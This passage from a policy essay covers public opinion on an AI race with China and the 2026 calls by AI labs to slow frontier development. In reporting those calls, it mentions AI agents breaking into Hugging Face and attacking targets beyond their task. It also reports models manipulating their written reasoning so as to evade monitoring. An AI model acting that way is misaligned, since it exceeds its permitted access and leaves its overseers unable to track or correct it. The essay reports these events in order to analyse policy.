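Only the Musk article changed opinion. It reduced agreement with the statement about military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. It did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The nationalist article had little effect on either statement.

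This result suggests that people become less willing to race when someone explains the harm racing might do. But the Hawking article gave the same warning about war and did not have the same effect. Perhaps its appeal to common humanity distracted readers from the danger, or perhaps they found Musk more convincing. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if none of the articles had an effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

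The weak effect of the nationalist article doesn't show that the race narrative is harmless either. Every respondent, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only what the article added to that claim. Measuring the effect of the claim itself would require a group that never read it.

The experiment also dates from 2019, when few people had used a chatbot and a story about an AI arms race was probably new to many respondents. Americans have heard much more about China and AI since then, so a short article might change fewer minds today.

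### Would Americans and Chinese accept international rules?

Any slowdown that includes China would require some form of international agreement. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 to test support for international regulation in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

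Safety mattered most to people's choices. Averaged over the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest. People in China also favored safety, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

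People in five of the countries preferred international regulation to national regulation. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this reflects the two countries' competitive positions, just as people's views on trade and environmental politics tend to follow their country's interests. It makes sense that people in Brazil or South Africa would want international rules for a technology that others control.

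This is discouraging for a treaty, but less than it may seem, because having no preference is different from being opposed. An American president who wanted an agreement would not have to overcome general hostility to international rules. The proposals also concerned the use of AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and didn't mention limits on building superintelligence or inspections to catch cheating. Across all seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others. People might see superintelligence the same way if they believed it could escape control.

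The study may also help explain why governments are less cautious than voters. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but by a smaller margin than other respondents. Most senior officials and executives come from this group. They may be more relaxed about AI because they expect to gain more from it or have heard more arguments for moving fast, but the difference alone doesn't establish the reason.

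### Wanting to lead and believing in a single winner

RAND asked people how important leadership in AI was, but not what would happen to a country that came second. Its survey therefore doesn't quite support its conclusion that the public shares the view of AI as a "must-win" competition, which it called "a resounding yes".

Wanting the United States to lead in AI is different from believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. A person might want the United States to lead because it would bring jobs, military strength or national pride, while expecting other countries to catch up in a few years. Someone else might expect the first builder to dominate, and for that reason want nobody to build it.

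In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans a question closer to the belief in a single winner, according to TIME. It asked about two strategies for the United States. Only 23 percent wanted the country to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Fifty percent wanted it to use its existing advantage to stop any country from building such AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements.

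Most people who chose an option picked the cautious one, but they may not have rejected the winner-take-all belief. That option assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to stop every other country, which is close to having a decisive advantage already. It also sounds safe and free of drawbacks, because the question didn't mention that China might refuse. People who think a decisive advantage is impossible had no way to say so.

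In its June survey, Pew asked Americans whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Fifty-one percent said it would, and only 7 percent said it would reduce the gap. Many Americans therefore expect unequal gains, but that answer is as consistent with twenty rich countries winning as with one. Expecting unequal gains is also evidently different from wanting the United States to come first, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap, by 60 percent to 45, but attached less importance to American leadership.

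None of these polls or experiments tests whether believing in a single winner makes people less willing to slow down. Zhang and Dafoe came closest, but they used articles about the danger of an arms race and the case for staying ahead, and didn't vary whether the loser could recover.

An experiment could do so with two short articles. One would report experts' reasons for thinking the first country to build superintelligence would keep its lead permanently. The other would report reasons for thinking its rival would catch up within a few years. The articles should be equally long, quote equally respected experts, and describe the same risk of losing control of AI and current gap between the United States and China. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell which difference had changed people's minds.

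After reading one article, each respondent would consider one of two policies, also chosen at random. In one, the United States would slow down alone. In the other, the United States and China would both slow down, with inspections to detect cheating. Finally, respondents would estimate the chance that the country in second place could catch up within ten years. If the two groups of readers gave similar estimates, the articles would have failed to change the belief, and the experiment would show little about the belief's effects.

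Suppose that 35 percent of people who read about a permanent lead supported slowing down alone and 60 percent supported the agreement, while the figures among the other readers were 50 and 60 percent. The belief would then have reduced support for acting alone by 15 points and left support for the agreement unchanged. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between these two effects, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, which is fewer than Pew surveyed in June.

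In theory, the belief should reduce support only for slowing down unilaterally, but voters may not reason that way. If the article about a permanent lead also reduced support for the agreement with inspections, the reason might be that people no longer trusted any inspection enough to risk a permanent loss. Negotiators could then lose public support for a treaty by emphasizing how much was at stake. The researchers could test this explanation by asking respondents how likely inspectors would be to catch China cheating.

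## What happened when leading AI companies asked to slow down in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, people at the companies building the most advanced AI began to argue for slowing its development. By mid-September, Anthropic, more than a thousand employees of competing labs, OpenAI's chief scientist and several chief executives had said the field might need to slow down. Most of them attached conditions about their competitors, and Dario Amodei tied his proposal to the American lead over China.

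### An offer, a petition and a warning

Anthropic was the first to ask, on June 4. Near the end of *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI while society and safety research caught up. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree beforehand on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

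Anthropic thought an agreement to slow down would be harder to police than nuclear arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. It also said that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It saw little use in pausing alone, since that would only change who led.

Anthropic's offer did not yet commit it to do anything, because nobody had the means to verify a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) overstated the offer by describing it as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause.

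In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment published with the statement, one supporter warned that the effort would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

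*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

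On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki (2026) went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out while working. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they could do more without writing it out.

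He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, but named no rival country and set no condition about China. Competition still influenced OpenAI, which he said was directing its research toward AI that improves itself because it believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

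Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, both American companies, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

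### Amodei's plan and its condition

In January 2026, Amodei still thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). On September 12, he published an essay calling for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

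He also thought a slowdown had become more useful. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, whereas current models were full of lessons. His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did.
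- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complied.

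The condition about China applied to the second step. Amodei wrote that any slowdown among democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. He also wanted tighter controls on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights to keep China from narrowing the gap, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* (2026).

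Under this condition, labs can't gain more time for safety work than the length of their lead, however much they slow down. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and Chinese labs continue at full speed. If the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese catch up after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they slow down by only a quarter, the Chinese catch up after 24 months. By then the Americans have made 18 months' worth of progress, so they have again gained six months.

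Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In June, David Sacks had estimated that the American lead was only six to nine months, so Amodei needed the lead to grow or China to slow down as well. This reasoning somewhat underestimates how long American labs could slow down without losing their lead, because Chinese labs advance partly by copying them and would have less to copy.

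Parrack (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the United States could progress three times as fast as China, and could slow by two thirds before China began to catch up.

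Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If three American companies each had a third of the American total, each would have three times China's computing power and, on the same assumption, would progress only about 1.7 times as fast as China. That would leave much less room to slow down. An agreement that let the companies share research could restore some of that room, but it would go well beyond the safety cooperation Amodei asked for.

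Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call too, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

### How Washington replied

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Axios had used the same phrase in January 2025 to paraphrase the views of Biden's departing officials.

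Donald Trump responded to the appeals on September 13, when reporters asked him about them at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He said "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the companies' concerns a "hoax".

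Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had called for something short of a moratorium, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Johnson's objection still partly applies, since even a modest slowdown would reduce the US lead.

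Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. He told the labs that he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected that they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

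Trump and Sacks gave conflicting accounts of the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly applied. Sacks thought regulation would help the leading companies by holding back their competitors. Sacks's account is a more plausible explanation of why a profitable company might ask for rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei acted to protect or increase profits.

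Sacks's advice to slow down without permission also did not address the labs' concern that a company slowing down alone might lose its position to a less careful rival. The lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws had taken this concern more seriously. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, they called on all the frontier labs to agree on a framework for pacing development. They thought coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

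Two weeks later, some chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown," Associated Press, September 2026). Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree to compete less, and a promise to improve products more slowly could look like such an agreement. But several executives can endorse the same essay without agreeing to anything, and their public statements set no common limit on what the companies could build.

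Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They could both be right, because a company can admit evaluators or delay a model without consulting its rivals, but an agreement between companies to limit the pace of AI development would reduce competition in at least one respect. In "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

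### How China replied

Chinese commentators saw the American dispute as being about how to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) interviewed several experts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, thought that American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological dominance and that the companies wanted to stop Chinese rivals from catching up. In his view, a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down, but he predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

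Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, at a research academy for international trade, blamed zero-sum thinking. He said Americans assume other countries will treat them the way they would treat those countries.

These experts had no evidence about what Amodei privately wanted, and a state newspaper chose which experts to quote. But they were right about his terms. He proposed slowing down only as much as the United States could while staying ahead, and making it harder for China to catch up in the meantime. Even a Chinese official who believed all of the essay's warnings about AI would have had little reason to like those terms.

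The plan might even have given China a reason to speed up. If the American slowdown lasts only as long as the American lead, a Chinese lab can shorten the slowdown by narrowing the gap. Amodei could answer that chip controls would prevent this, and that his third step offered China a proper agreement later. But the controls would begin before the negotiations, so China would have to accept being held back before it knew what it would get in return.

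Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He called for all sides to develop AI together and criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese regulators were warning about loss of control that same month, and the Party journal *Qiushi* did so in November, so the suspicion of American motives did not come from indifference to the danger.

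### The diplomacy that followed

Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit later in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't limit what either country builds, and neither would have to reveal much about its models to use it.

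Other governments tried to involve more countries and companies. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026).

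The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google stayed out even though the agreement would have required much less than the slowdown Amodei had called for, which Hassabis had supported two months earlier. The absence of the two governments mattered more, because no agreement can reassure either of them about a rival that has not joined.

On November 23, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year"). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure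 of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (November 2026, "We need to draw a line in the sand").

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the British proposal an advantage over the Paris Call. But AI could change a lot in a year. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September, and a fifth to nearly half of that period had passed with the G20 presidency yet to begin. None of these initiatives included a limit on the pace of development, although independent checks would help enforce one.

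### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Axios describes the pause as covering parts of the company's frontier development. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model involved. It acted without waiting for its American rivals or for China, so a leading lab can evidently stop alone for a short time. However, two weeks is only 5 to 8 percent of a lead of six to nine months, and OpenAI was responding to its own accident.

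The Trump administration held back more models than any of the companies' appeals did. In June it used export-control law to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a few weeks, because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures delayed products, though not necessarily the research behind them. Officials who refused to slow AI down in general were still willing to delay particular models they thought were dangerous.

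The September appeals led to more monitoring. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Trump's administration thus accepted part of Amodei's first step within weeks of Trump calling the companies' concerns a hoax. Monitoring is a modest concession, as Puel noted when Anthropic first offered it, because evaluators can report that a lab is moving too fast but cannot make it slow down. Still, any agreement to slow down would need something like it to work.

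There is little sign that development slowed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November ("Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol", November 2026), about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but this finding mostly concerns the months before Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether he changed the company's pace afterward. He had warned that progress would "still seem fast" during a slowdown. A lab could therefore be speeding up while going slower than it otherwise would have, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was holding back.

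Part of the difficulty is that nobody had defined a slowdown precisely enough to measure one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht wrote of pacing that "no one knows what that means". He warned that until someone explained how it would work, opponents would attack proposals that nobody had made and supporters would promise benefits that might never appear. Johnson's remarks about a moratorium fit his description of opponents. Leicht still expected governments to try some form of pacing soon, and feared they would choose a badly designed one.

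In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would set a "speed limit" to prevent fully self-improving AI and require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. He still rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that AI could be built safely, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He attached no condition about China to that promise, though a rival's decision to continue would matter most in that situation.

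Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, but did not really argue, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei's preference for slowing down rather than stopping depends on that assumption. Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

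### What explains each position?

Amodei shows that someone can believe AI would give a decisive advantage and still ask to slow down. His comparison of swordsmen and Marines implied such an advantage, and in November he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to have feared China about as much when he thought a slowdown was impossible as when he called for one, so that fear can't explain his change of mind. Growing fear of AI, the reason he gave, explains it better. His belief about China explains why he would slow down only as far as the American lead allowed.

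Commercial interest may have made the decision easier, since slowing every company equally would tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

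This explanation works less well for Altman and Musk, who endorsed the proposal although Anthropic was ahead of them. They might still have expected to benefit, since all three companies would gain from rules that held back newcomers or Chinese labs offering cheap models. Commercial interest could therefore explain support from both leaders and followers, so the endorsements alone are poor evidence of whether it was the motive. How companies respond to binding rules is better evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI was more willing to invite outside evaluators than to accept a law requiring them.

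Pachocki's warning is the hardest to explain by rivalry with China or commercial interest. He didn't mention China, and he published the warning three days after OpenAI's biggest release of the year. He had worked on these models for years and described in detail why he was losing confidence in the company's ability to monitor them, so fear of AI is the simplest explanation.

Among the officials who refused, Bessent came closest to a winner-take-all belief. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, almost no reduction in risk could justify losing the lead. But his conclusion also depended on doubting that China would pause too or that inspectors could confirm it. Without that doubt, the same belief would have given him a reason to negotiate.

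Trump probably believes in a single winner less than his slogan suggests. He also said that robots would not take over the world, and someone who sees no danger has no reason to slow down, however much winning matters. His willingness to sell advanced chips to China suggests that he doesn't think losing the race would be irreversible. Similarly, officials such as Sriram Krishnan doubted that AGI was near, so to them a slowdown would sacrifice sales and growth to prevent something they didn't expect to happen.

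Sacks's position owes more to his dislike of regulation than to a belief that AI is a winner-take-all race. He probably wouldn't have told the leading American labs to go ahead and slow down by themselves if he thought a lead of six to nine months would decide the future. Johnson's views fit ordinary economic rivalry, and he too preferred to leave safety to the companies. Huang dismissed the risks, a belief that matches his financial interests because he sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold.

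Distrust best explains the Chinese experts' reaction. They doubted that Americans who asked for restraint would practice it themselves. They didn't argue that AI was safe or that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. Ma had the same worry about American companies, and what happened over the next two months gave him little reason to drop it.
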